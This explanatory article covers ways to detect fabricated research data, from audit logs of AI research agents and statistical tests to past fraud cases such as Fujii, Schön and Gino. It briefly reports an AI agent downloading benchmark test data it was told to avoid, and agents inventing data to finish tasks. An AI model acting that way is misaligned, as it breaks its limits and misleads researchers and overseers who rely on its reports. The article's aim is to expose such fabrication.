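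They also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who could question an AI auditor with access to the checkpoints found an average of 3.5, while the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The groups are too small for a precise estimate, but the difference is large.

The auditor also caught a real violation. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a protein benchmark despite instructions to avoid it. The researchers identified the round in which the download happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the source and continued from there. Without the checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project.

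### Should journals require full logs?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete trace logs and code with every paper by an AI research system. The evidence favours this, since auditors did much better with logs in both studies that compared auditing with and without them. Queen and colleagues' results suggest that journals should also specify a format, because a folder of unsorted files would meet the requirement but give auditors little useful information. RO-Crate or PROV would be a reasonable first choice.

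The logs are cheap to store because they are mostly text, but reading them takes much more work. If each step of an 800-step run takes up 500 words, the log is 400,000 words long, and no volunteer reviewer will read it. An AI auditor can, but a cheaper auditor can miss more. When Siow and colleagues replaced RIDAR's second model with a weaker one from the same family, recall fell by 29 percentage points. A person also has to judge what the auditor flags, and PLOS ONE's backlog of 1,000 minor corrections suggests that journals are short of staff for this kind of work.

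Privacy is a stronger objection. A full log may contain patients' records, passwords, unpublished ideas or a colleague's messages, and authors can't easily check hundreds of thousands of words for them. Journals could keep logs confidential and open them only to auditors. Authors could also put the entries in a hash tree, which would let readers check the public entries without seeing the private ones. They would need to add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could work out a short entry, such as a patient's age, by hashing every possible value.

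The most serious problem is that a plausible log is easy to fake. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match the flaws they had planted, and a dishonest author could edit one to hide a flaw or have a language model write an entire log. A requirement that accepted any log could even favour cheats, because auditors could find real mistakes in an honest log but not in an invented one.

Journals should use a log that the author could have edited to find honest mistakes, but give it little weight as evidence that a paper is free of fraud. To check for fraud, they would need logs that the platform signed and timestamped during the run, and would need to re-execute some of the recorded steps. They could do this for a random sample of papers and for any paper whose results would affect patients or policy.

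Even a genuine log covers only one run, so an author could run an agent ten times and submit only the log with the best result. Numbering each run in a public log when it starts would reveal the other nine, just as numbering raw files reveals when one is missing.

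## Statistical tests for fabricated numbers

Many papers and datasets come without a log, so a reader who doubts them has only the numbers to examine. Forensic statistical tests work without an earlier copy of the data, so they can sometimes expose figures that were false from the start. A published mean and sample size allow one or two checks, while a full spreadsheet allows dozens.

### Means that cannot exist

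The simplest test needs only a pocket calculator and checks whether a reported mean is possible for the sample size. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives the example of a hypothetical paper in which 28 people rate how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. Since 5.19 × 28 is 145.32, the closest possible totals are 145 and 146, but 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 ratings could produce the reported mean.

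GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. If *N* people give whole-number answers and a paper reports their mean *M* to *D* decimal places, the total *S* must be a whole number that satisfies

$$\left(M - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-D}\right) N \;\le\; S \;<\; \left(M + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-D}\right) N$$

For the pig ratings, this range runs from 145.18 to 145.46 and contains no whole number.

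The test works best on small groups. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a randomly mistyped mean has about a 72% chance of failing. With 75 people the chance is 25%, but a paper with six wrong means still has an 82% chance of at least one failure. With 100 people or more, every mean with two decimal places passes. Percentages with one decimal place can be tested in groups of up to 1,000, because 29.1% is the three-decimal fraction 0.291.

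Brown and Heathers searched 260 articles from leading psychology journals and found 71 with means they could test. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and two of the articles needed extensive corrections. The researchers who shared their data may have had the least to hide, so these datasets do not show how many of the other impossible means were honest mistakes.

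An impossible mean is more worrying when it reproduces the published test statistic exactly. Authors normally calculate the statistic from unrounded data, so recalculating it from the rounded means usually gives a slightly different answer. When the two match exactly, Brown and Heathers suspect that someone invented the mean and typed it into an online calculator.

### When GRIM gives a false alarm

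GRIM only works on means of whole-number data, so it cannot test the mean of a set of pesticide concentrations. Ages are a common source of error, because some researchers record whole years and others calculate decimals from a date of birth. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects examples of this mistake and several others.

A checker can wrongly call a mean impossible by overlooking that each score combines several questions. If 28 people each answer three questions on a whole-number scale, the mean of all the answers comes from 84 whole numbers. A mean of 5.19 is then possible, since 436/84 is 5.190, although 28 whole numbers could not produce it. A critic reported impossible means in experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, and the experimenters replied that each score averaged two or three ratings.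 Some of the means were possible once the right number of ratings was used.

Missing answers can also cause a false alarm, because the mean may come from fewer people than the paper's stated sample. Wrongly assuming that a final zero was dropped can cause one too. For 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if it was rounded to one decimal place, but a mean of 3.40 is not. A careful reader would therefore call a mean "impossible if all 28 people answered one whole-number question", and check those conditions before contacting anyone.

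### Rebuilding the possible answers

GRIMMER extends the same arithmetic to standard deviations, which measure how widely the values spread. SPRITE, which Heathers and others introduced in 2018, reconstructs datasets that could have produced a published mean and standard deviation. It starts with any set of allowed answers with the published mean. It then changes two answers at a time, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, so that the mean stays fixed while the standard deviation moves toward the published one. Repeating this from many starting points produces a range of possible datasets.

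Suppose 24 people answer on the seven-point scale, and the paper reports a mean of 1.50. Their answers add up to 36, only 12 points above the minimum, so at most two people can have answered 7. The standard deviation is largest, at 1.69, if two people answered 7 and the other 22 answered 1. No dataset fits a larger reported value, such as 1.90. A reported value of 1.69 fits only that split, and a reader can ask whether it is believable.

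Most summary statistics are compatible with many datasets, so SPRITE cannot identify the real one. It is mainly useful for showing what the data would have to look like for the published figures to be right.

### Groups that are too alike

Randomised trials allow another test of summary figures. These trials assign patients to groups by chance, and their papers usually begin with a table of each group's average age, weight and other measurements before treatment. Any differences between the groups in this table should be due to chance, so statisticians know roughly how large the differences should be. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, based a test on this.

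For each baseline variable, a statistical test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the one reported. In a properly randomised trial, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely. Someone who invents two groups may make them too similar, which gives p-values near 1. Groups that differ too much give p-values near 0.

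One variable proves little, so the test combines all of them. A standard formula for this is Stouffer's method:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Phi^{-1}(p_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of variables, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each p-value into a position on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve. If five variables each have a p-value of 0.95, each contributes 1.645, and *Z* is 3.68. If the variables are independent, the groups would be this similar by chance in only about one in 8,500 trials, although none of the five p-values would look odd alone.

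Carlisle applied the first version of his method to trials by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. Later simulations suggested that its calculation was incorrect, and he and his colleagues published a correction in *Calculating the probability of random sampling for continuous variables* (2015). He then screened 5,087 trials from eight journals. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that more than 80 of them, or about 1.6%, had extreme p-values.

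An extreme p-value can occur without fraud. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated trials with a combined p-value below 0.01 and retracted PREDIMED, a large diet trial whose value was below $10^{-21}$. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, treats PREDIMED as the one exception among his earlier findings because deceit did not cause its extreme value.

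### Rounding, correlation and skewed data

Critics have questioned whether honest trials produce evenly spread p-values. They may not, partly because papers round their figures. If two groups have average heights of 170.2 and 169.8 centimetres and the paper gives both as 170, the groups appear identical and the p-value is 1. The manual for a trial-checking program on CRAN, the software archive for the statistics language R, warns that p-values are evenly spread when calculated from raw data but not from published summaries. Carlisle allows for this by calculating the p-value in several ways, including simulation, and keeping the one closest to 0.5.

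The formula also assumes that the variables are independent, but some, such as height and weight, are correlated. If chance gives two groups similar heights, their weights will probably be similar too, and the formula counts much the same evidence twice. In the example above, a correlation of 0.3 among the five converted p-values would raise the probability from one in 8,500 to about one in 150.

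*Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* (Betensky and Chiou, 2017) simulated properly randomised trials with the same sample sizes and variables as 33 real trials whose randomisation another team had questioned. Even moderate correlation among the variables could substantially raise the rate of false alarms, as could a large number of variables if some were discrete.

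Correlation between baseline variables is a problem when a test combines the p-values within one trial as if they were independent. This is probably compatible with the finding by Bolland, Avenell and colleagues (2019) that rounding affected the spread of baseline p-values but correlation did not. Correlation leaves each individual p-value uniformly distributed, so p-values pooled from many trials can still look uniform. *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* also distinguishes p-values that are individually uniform from those that are also independent.

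Skewed data seem to matter less. The usual tests assume a bell-shaped curve, but some variables are often skewed, such as age in trials of diseases of old age. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* cites simulations in which skew had little effect. It also warns that small changes in the data can push a trial across a threshold, which is a good reason not to draw different conclusions from p-values of 0.009 and 0.011.

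Yes-or-no variables such as smoking cause a separate problem. *Baseline P value distributions in randomized trials* found that p-values were evenly spread for continuous measurements but not for categorical ones. The best remedy may be to compare suspect trials with authentic trials instead of a theoretical distribution. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* did this using the p-values of a large number of authentic trials, which contain the same rounding and correlation.

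### Last digits and first digits

Anyone who has the full table can check the last digits of individual values. The last digit of a precise measurement is close to random, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear last in about a tenth of the readings. People who invent numbers may favour some digits.

A chi-squared test measures how unevenly the final digits are distributed. For each digit, it squares the gap between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then it adds the results for all ten digits. In 200 readings, each final digit should occur about 20 times. If 7 and 8 occur 40 times each and the other digits 15 times each, the total is 50. Random digits would produce a total that high in fewer than one in a million datasets.

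Digits can be unevenly distributed for many innocent reasons. Nurses often round blood pressure to the nearest 5 or 10, some instruments display only even digits, and converting inches to centimetres makes certain final digits more common. The test also needs at least about 50 values.

Benford's law concerns the first digit. In many collections of numbers, the share that begins with the digit *d* is

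$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Benford's law predicts that about 30.1% of the numbers in a dataset begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. It works for quantities that span several powers of ten, such as the populations of towns. It fails for adult heights in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1, and for concentrations in a river that are all between 2 and 6 micrograms per litre. Most laboratory measurements have a limited range, so a poor fit to the law is usually not evidence of fabrication.

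Simple digit patterns can still be strong evidence of fabrication. One trial submitted to *Anaesthesia* reported 32 patient counts, all of them even, such as 26 of 100 with no nausea and 66 of 100 who needed one dose of painkiller. If odd and even counts were equally likely, this would happen about once in four billion trials.

### Repeated rows and missing relationships

Someone who wants to add fake patients to a dataset can copy existing rows and change a few values. Carlisle looks for such copies by colouring spreadsheet cells by value, so that repeated blocks stand out, and by plotting each column in its original order. He also compares only the decimal part of each value, which exposes a copy even if someone has added 1 or 2 to each number. To judge whether a repeated sequence could be due to chance, he shuffles the values many times and counts how often a similar repeat appears.

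Even an experienced reader can miss copied rows. Carlisle edited one paper through five revisions before *Anaesthesia* published it in March 2019. The journal then obtained the spreadsheet, with 536 rows and 91 columns, and he found many copied segments after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. In another case he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had fabricated the data.

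Real measurements are related to each other in ways that a fabricator may not know about or be able to imitate. The most common sign of fabrication is a missing relationship, such as patients' weight being unrelated to their height, but a relationship can also be too neat.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a language model write scripts to generate measurements from a short-circuited electrical circuit, and they measured a real circuit for comparison. Resistance should equal voltage divided by current. In the real data, resistance typically differed from this value by about 0.006 ohms, because every measurement has its own error. In the generated data, the difference was about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, which is within a computer's rounding error. The script had evidently calculated one column from the others. This is only one experiment, and an honest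 laboratory might also calculate resistance instead of measuring it, so an investigator should first ask how the column was made.

These checks are unlikely to catch tampering with a single value, because a false reading of 2.4 can look as ordinary as the true reading of 4.2. They can also miss a change to the whole table, such as an altered calibration slope, because the correlations between columns stay the same.

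### Tests on known fabrications

Most of these methods became known because they helped expose fabrication, but those successes are little evidence of how often the methods work. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink and colleagues (2019) measured how often they work by asking researchers to fabricate data and mixing it with real data.

In the first study, 39 psychologists made up means and standard deviations for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. Each could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose fabrication was hardest to detect could win $50 more. Genuine results from 36 laboratories served as the comparison. In the second study, 28 researchers, mostly at Dutch universities, invented response times for individual participants in the Stroop task, where people name the colour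 of a word that spells a different colour. These were compared with 21 genuine datasets.

The table includes the AUROC, a common measure of how well a test ranks records. It is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen false record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Fabricated sets flagged | Genuine sets flagged | AUROC |
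|---|---|---|---|
| Summary figures: too many high p-values (differences between the sexes) | 12 of 39 | 6 of 36 | 0.50 |
| Summary figures: standard deviations too alike | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 | 0.83 |
| Individual data: Benford's law (mean response times, matching colours) | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 | 0.04 |
| Individual data: last digits | at most 2 of 28 | at most 2 of 21 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Individual data: standard deviations too alike | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 | 1.00 |
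| Individual data: digits, standard deviations and correlations combined | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 | 0.96 |

The best test of the summary figures produced no false positives but missed 30 of the 39 fabrications. Benford's law was misleading for response times, because the invented numbers fitted it better than the real ones did. Checking last digits, perhaps the best-known test for fabrication, did not help either.

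The test of standard deviations in the individual data ranked every fabricated dataset as more suspicious than every genuine one, which gives it a perfect AUROC. But it also flagged every genuine dataset, because the theory behind the test fitted real response times so badly that all 49 sets fell below the usual threshold. An investigator who tested a single suspect dataset against the theory alone would have flagged it whether or not the data were real. Hartgerink and colleagues therefore recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic.

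The size of the effect was a much simpler clue and nearly as accurate. People who fabricate an effect tend to make it too large, and only three of the 28 invented Stroop effects fell within the range of the genuine ones (AUROC 0.98). Effect size was a weaker clue in the anchoring study, with an AUROC of about 0.75 for each experiment and about 0.6 for the 11 people who said they had used a random number generator. That lower figure matters because research agents usually invent data with a script that generates random numbers. However, the second study found no consistent difference, and both groups were small.

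### What patient records added

Carlisle found false data much more often when he had a spreadsheet of individual patient records. Between February 2017 and March 2020, *Anaesthesia* received 526 randomised trials, and he had these records for 153 of them. He found false data in 67 of the 153 (44%), but in only six of the other 373 (2%). He counted duplicated data, impossible values and wrong calculations as false, whether or not the authors knew about them. He classed 40 of the trials with patient records and three of those without as "zombies", meaning their flaws were bad enough to justify retraction.

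The trials with spreadsheets and those without were not alike. Until early 2019, the journal asked for spreadsheets mainly when something had already raised suspicion. After that, it asked for them routinely from seven countries that submitted many papers, including China, Egypt and India. The gap remained after this change. From March 2019, he found false data in 59 of 137 trials with spreadsheets and in two of 75 without. But the two groups still differed in their mix of countries, and he made all the judgements himself, knowing where each trial came from. The 44% is therefore not an estimate for trials in general. The comparison does show that readers can detect few cases of false data from summary figures alone.

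His results also show roughly how well the baseline test performs. Of the 73 trials with false data, only 12 had a combined p-value below 0.01, so the test would have missed 61. It would also have flagged 13 of the other 453 trials. These figures probably overstate the test's performance, because low p-values prompted most of the early requests for spreadsheets.

Carlisle concluded that editors should review patient records before publishing any randomised trial. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes a later pilot at the same journal. For nine months from June 2023, an editor asked for the patient records and analysis code of every randomised trial sent out for peer review.

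### Data made by language models

In 2023, three eye specialists asked GPT-4 to invent a clinical trial of two kinds of corneal transplant and to make one of them look better. The model produced records for 300 patients, whose results contradicted those of real trials. AI Scholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023) reports that two biostatisticians, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, examined the data and found many patients whose names did not match their sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between eyesight before and after surgery.

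A second examiner, Wjst, found other flaws in the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* No values were missing, which almost never happens in a real trial, and some planned operations took place at weekends. But Wjst did not expect much correlation between eyesight before and after this surgery, so the examiners disagreed about one of the main signs of fabrication. Only real data from similar patients could settle the disagreement.

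Wjst then joined the eye specialists for a larger test. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional trials and ran 304 forensic tests on them. Of those tests, 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. These included 12 mismatches between names and gender, 12 cases of first visits at weekends, nine errors in calculating ages and seven cases of repetitive last digits.

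The researchers then built a custom version of the model with detailed instructions to avoid such signs. The 12 datasets it produced failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%), and four passed as authentic. The other eight still had problems, such as suspiciously shaped distributions.

Those 14 failures average about 1.2 per dataset, out of roughly 25 tests each. If each test had the usual 5% false-positive rate, a genuine dataset would fail about as many. An examiner who only counted failures could hardly tell a fabricated dataset from a genuine one, although some failures, such as mismatched names, would be stronger evidence of fabrication than others.

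Forensic tests are therefore much more useful against careless fabrication than against fabrication by someone who knows the tests. Bernd Pulverer, chief editor of *EMBO Reports*, predicted in 2023 that people would use AI to defeat any screening method as soon as they knew what it looked for. The experiment with GPT-4o confirmed his prediction within about a year, and that model is now old. An agent that fills an empty file just to finish its task has little reason to hide the signs of fabrication, and its data will probably look more like the first 12 datasets.

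### A detector for AI-made tables

Most papers contain tables of results but no raw data. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tested whether a program could recognise invented tables in papers on natural language processing. They had GPT-4o write 976 complete papers with made-up results, based on the abstracts of real studies, and collected 1,012 recent papers written by people. When three doctoral students tried to tell real tables from invented ones by eye in a set of 50, their AUROC was only 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

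The detector uses a separate language model to measure how predictable a table is. It scores the headings and row labels without the numbers, then the numbers without the labels. Invented tables tend to have conventional labels but unusual numbers for a table of that kind. The detector also checks for excessive regularity, because invented columns more often repeat values or rise steadily from top to bottom. It combines these signs into a score for the whole paper.

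Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag about 5% of genuine papers. They then tested it on new papers from GPT-4o and on 197 papers from GPT-5.2, a later model whose output had not been used to develop the detector.

| | GPT-4o papers | GPT-5.2 papers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| Fabricated papers flagged | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Genuine papers flagged | 5.4% | 5.4% |

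Despite an AUROC of 0.883, the detector missed nearly four in five of the GPT-5.2 papers at this threshold. If such a model fabricated 2% of a journal's submissions, only about one in 13 flagged papers would actually be fabricated. Other versions of the detector did worse on GPT-5.2, including one that caught 86% of the GPT-4o papers but 6% of those from GPT-5.2.

This makes it doubtful that the detector would work on papers written by still newer models, such as the GPT-6-Astra that Lee and colleagues tested. Retraining it on each new model's papers would presumably help for a while, but a journal rarely knows which model a dishonest author used. The benchmark also included no papers by AI agents that had run real experiments and written up the results. The detector may therefore partly be detecting how GPT-4o lays out tables, and could flag an honest paper that an agent wrote. Huang and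 colleagues recommend it only for choosing which papers a person should read first, and warn against treating its flags as evidence of misconduct or using them to estimate how common fabrication is.

### Passing a test and failing one

A dataset that passes these tests may still be false. Levayer and colleagues checked 167 trials of spinal treatments, found no sign of systematic fraud, and told readers they could generally assume such trials were genuine. A reply, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025), calls it unwise to infer either the presence or the absence of fraud from published figures. Passing a test rules out only the errors that the test can detect, and passing a GRIM test on 200 people does not rule out even those.

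When a test flags a dataset, an editor should first check the test's assumptions, such as whether the answers were whole numbers and whether the baseline variables were independent. If the anomaly remains, the editor can ask for the raw data and compare them with records that the authors could not easily have altered. For the river table, these would be the chromatograph's signed raw files and its list of injected samples. If a research agent prepared the table, the editor may be able to tell immediately from its trace log whether it read the values from a file or generated them.

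Several unrelated anomalies are stronger evidence than one, but a paper need not fail every test to be suspect. Hartgerink and colleagues note that fabricated data may be irregular in one respect and normal in another, which is one of their reasons for opposing large-scale automatic screening. If the same researchers have other suspicious papers, an investigator can find which tests reveal anomalies in one paper and then apply them to the rest.

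An anomaly may have a harmless explanation. *Anaesthesia* published two of the trials with false data after the authors had corrected what Carlisle took to be unintentional and fairly minor errors. When authors cannot explain an anomaly, only an investigation with access to people and original records can establish whether they made a mistake or invented the data. Such investigations are slow, and in one case the journal was still waiting more than a year after asking an institution to investigate.

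Rejection alone does not keep false data out of the literature. Of the trials in which Carlisle found false data, 24 later appeared in print, 21 of them in other journals. An editor who rejects a paper for false data also needs to tell the authors' institution, because the next journal may never ask for the spreadsheet.

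## How past frauds were exposed

Many investigations of false data began when someone noticed something simple, such as two identical graphs or a table that was too tidy. Official inquiries found that Yoshitaka Fujii, Jan Hendrik Schön and Diederik Stapel had made up data. In the other cases below, journals withdrew the papers, but the people involved dispute who falsified the data or whether anyone did.

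### Side effects that were too alike

Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published many trials of drugs for nausea after surgery. In 2000 Peter Kranke and two colleagues in Germany wrote to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* that his results were "incredibly nice", because in paper after paper headaches were almost equally common in every treatment group. Fujii replied by asking how much evidence would be enough, and he kept publishing for another decade.

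In 2012 Carlisle applied his baseline test to 168 of Fujii's trials and concluded that chance could not plausibly explain the figures. That June, an inquiry by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists reported on 212 of Fujii's papers. It found fabricated data in 172 and no sign of fabrication in three, and could not decide about the other 37.

Kranke's group saw the problem from the published tables alone, but 12 years passed before anyone with access to hospital records and co-authors investigated.

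### The same noise in different graphs

Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported spectacular results with transistors made of organic materials. In 2001 he was publishing a paper about every eight days. The following spring, after a tip from inside Bell Labs, Lydia Sohn of Princeton and Paul McEuen of Cornell compared his graphs. They found that graphs from different experiments had the same noise, the small random variation in any electrical measurement. Noise never repeats between real experiments, even when their average curves match.

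Schön said he had sent a journal the wrong graph by mistake, but this became harder to believe as more duplicate graphs turned up. A committee appointed by Bell Labs investigated 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16, all dating from 1998 to 2001. He had used the same curves for different materials and calculated others from equations. The committee could not check the original measurements because he had kept no proper notebooks and had deleted the raw files, which he blamed on a lack of disk space. He admitted mistakes but maintained that the effects were real. *Science*, *Nature* and the *Physical Review* journals withdrew 21 papers.

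### Junior colleagues at Tilburg

Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, often told his co-authors that he had collected questionnaires at schools, and gave them a finished dataset. Three young researchers at Tilburg University gathered evidence for months and reported him to their head of department in August 2011. He confessed within weeks. Committees at the three universities where he had worked found fraud in 55 papers and in ten doctoral theses by students who had trusted his data.

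The Tilburg committee learned that other young researchers and two professors had raised doubts earlier, without result. Statistics could have supported their doubts, because Stapel's invented averages were too similar to one another. A post on Data Colada, a blog on research methods by Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, explains why a milder explanation, that a researcher tried many analyses until one worked, does not fit this pattern: such a researcher has no reason to make the averages alike.

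### A survey that nobody could repeat

In December 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green of Columbia University. It reported that a single doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser made people more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted for months.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then at Berkeley, wanted to extend LaCour's study, but far fewer people answered their survey than he had reported for his. They called the survey company he had named, and its staff knew nothing of the project. With Peter Aronow of Yale, they then examined the dataset LaCour had posted. His participants' opinions before any conversation closely matched those in a 2012 national survey, and their later answers looked like the earlier ones with random noise added.

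They published their report on 19 May 2015, and *Science* retracted the paper nine days later at Green's request. In its retraction notice, *Science* cited false statements about funding and payments to participants, and the lack of original data, but made no finding that LaCour had fabricated data. LaCour admitted the false statements but stood by his findings and did not agree to the retraction. He said he had deleted the raw data to protect participants.

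### A database that nobody could inspect

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of 96,032 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals, which linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug three days later. The records came from Surgisphere, a small US company that belonged to Sapan Desai, a co-author of the paper.

Readers soon noticed that the study included more Australian deaths than Australia had officially recorded by that date. Surgisphere said the error came from assigning one hospital to the wrong continent. More than 100 scientists signed an open letter asking for the data to be checked. The other authors arranged an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. The other authors withdrew the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication, and the *New England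 Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere study the same day. Desai defended the database, and no public inquiry has established whether it was real, partly real or invented.

### Car mileages in two fonts

A 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of at the bottom. Its five authors included Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School and Dan Ariely of Duke University. Two of its three studies contained altered data. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), by the Data Colada team, argues that two different people were responsible.

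In the third study, customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 more miles (10.3%) than those who signed at the bottom. In 2020 a team that included the original authors failed to replicate the paper's laboratory result and posted the old data. They had noticed that the two groups' average odometer readings already differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, as Data Colada recounts. Random assignment should not produce a gap that size among thousands of customers.

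Anonymous researchers examined the posted file and took their doubts to Data Colada, which published the analysis in August 2021. Most real drivers cover a moderate distance, and a few drive much more. In this file, every distance from zero to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and no car had gone further. A spreadsheet's random number function produces this pattern if someone sets its upper limit to 50,000.

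The fonts were evidence of a second change. The first odometer readings were half in Calibri and half in Cambria, and each Calibri row had a near match in Cambria with the same number of cars and slightly higher mileage. *A scandal in Tedhemia (2021)* quotes Data Colada's explanation that someone copied the original rows and added a random number from 0 to 1,000 to each reading. Customers tend to round their mileage, and many of the Calibri readings were round numbers, but the Cambria readings were not.

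PNAS retracted the paper in 2021. In 2023 the insurer, The Hartford, told NPR that it had supplied data on about 6,000 cars, but the published study had more than 20,000. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denies falsifying them. In 2024 he wrote that a Duke inquiry had found the data to be false but had found no evidence that he falsified them or knowingly used false data. Duke has not published its findings.

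### A spreadsheet's calculation order

In the paper's first study, 101 people solved puzzles for money and then claimed their travel expenses on a form. The spreadsheet was sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, but eight rows were duplicated or out of sequence. Those eight rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction.

An Excel file is a bundle of smaller files, and one of these, calcChain.xml, stores the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. This is normally the order in which someone entered them, and moving a row does not change it, so the Data Colada team could see where some rows had been before. Participant 7 was in row 70, among people who had signed at the bottom. In the calculation order, row 70 came between rows 3 and 4, which held participants 3 and 10 of the control group. Placing participant 7 there would put the participant numbers in sequence,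 so someone had probably moved the row out of the control group.

One of the rows had moved within its own group, so the move could not have helped the hypothesis, and Uri and colleagues could not explain every odd pattern in the file. The calculation order also does not record who moved a row. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino says that Uri and colleagues and Harvard both reached wrong conclusions.

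Harvard had better evidence, a copy of the data from the research assistant who ran the study. According to lawsuit exhibits that Data Colada describes, many of the published values were higher than the assistant's in the group that the authors expected to claim more. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard told PNAS the study was invalid because of "alteration of the data". For another of Gino's papers, Harvard's report lists 104 altered rows, some of which Data Colada reproduces. One participant's seven ratings had each dropped by two or three points.

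### Gino's case against Harvard

Harvard Business School's investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. Before then, Harvard had not revoked any professor's tenure since it formalised its tenure rules eight decades ago (Ethier, 2026, *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*). Gino denies the allegations. In 2023 she sued Harvard and the Data Colada team for $25 million, but the judge dismissed her defamation claims because she is a public figure and had not shown malice (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*).

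The lawsuit has led to a second dispute about a file. In October 2023 Gino announced that she had found the correct dataset for the puzzle study, and that it matched the published results. Harvard alleges that she fabricated it. Its forensic expert compared two dates on the file (Simonsohn, 2026, *Metadata Falsificada*). Excel recorded that the file was last saved on 23 September 2023, but the laptop's operating system dated it to July 2010. Saving a file updates both dates and copying it updates only the operating system's date, so that date should never be the older one. The expert concluded that someone had backdated the file.

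On 23 September 2023 the laptop's event log recorded a USB drive being connected, and 18 seconds later the file was copied from the drive over an older file of the same name. A 2021 copy of the laptop still contained the older file. Gino has sworn that neither she nor anyone acting for her created a backdated file, and that she found a genuine file among materials from her former office.

On 2 November 2026 the judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims without a trial. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the judge stressed he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct. Gino has asked him to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. She also argues that Harvard's finding on a 2020 paper relied on a timeline of computer files that Harvard's expert disagreed with. *Former HBS Professor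 Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that Harvard's defamation counterclaim about the disputed dataset and its request for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence are still pending.

Another assistant's file has since led to a new allegation. Adam Grant, who wrote a 2011 paper on leadership with Gino and David Hofmann, gave Data Colada the assistant's early spreadsheet of how many T-shirts each participant had folded. *Data Falsificada #5* (2026) compares it with the published data, which are in a file that lists Gino as its author. The counts differ for 29 of 159 people. The assistant warned that someone may have corrected some values later, but Data Colada argues that such corrections would be few and random and cannot explain the differences. The 2011 paper was not among the four that Harvard asked journals to retract or amend.

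### Raw files that sat for years

In 2006 Kyle Hyndman, then a graduate student, asked for the data behind a 2002 paper on procrastination, in which Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people work better with evenly spaced deadlines than with ones they set themselves. He received the spreadsheets by email. Hyndman grew more worried about the data over the years, and in 2023 he sent the files to the Data Colada team and began a replication with Alberto Bisin.

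A replication did not find the effect reported in a *Psychological Science* paper. In the post *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), the Data Colada team reproduced the paper's published averages from the old data files. They found an implausibly large effect, repeated values, and measurements that should have been related but were not, and concluded that someone had tampered with the data. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, two days after the post appeared.

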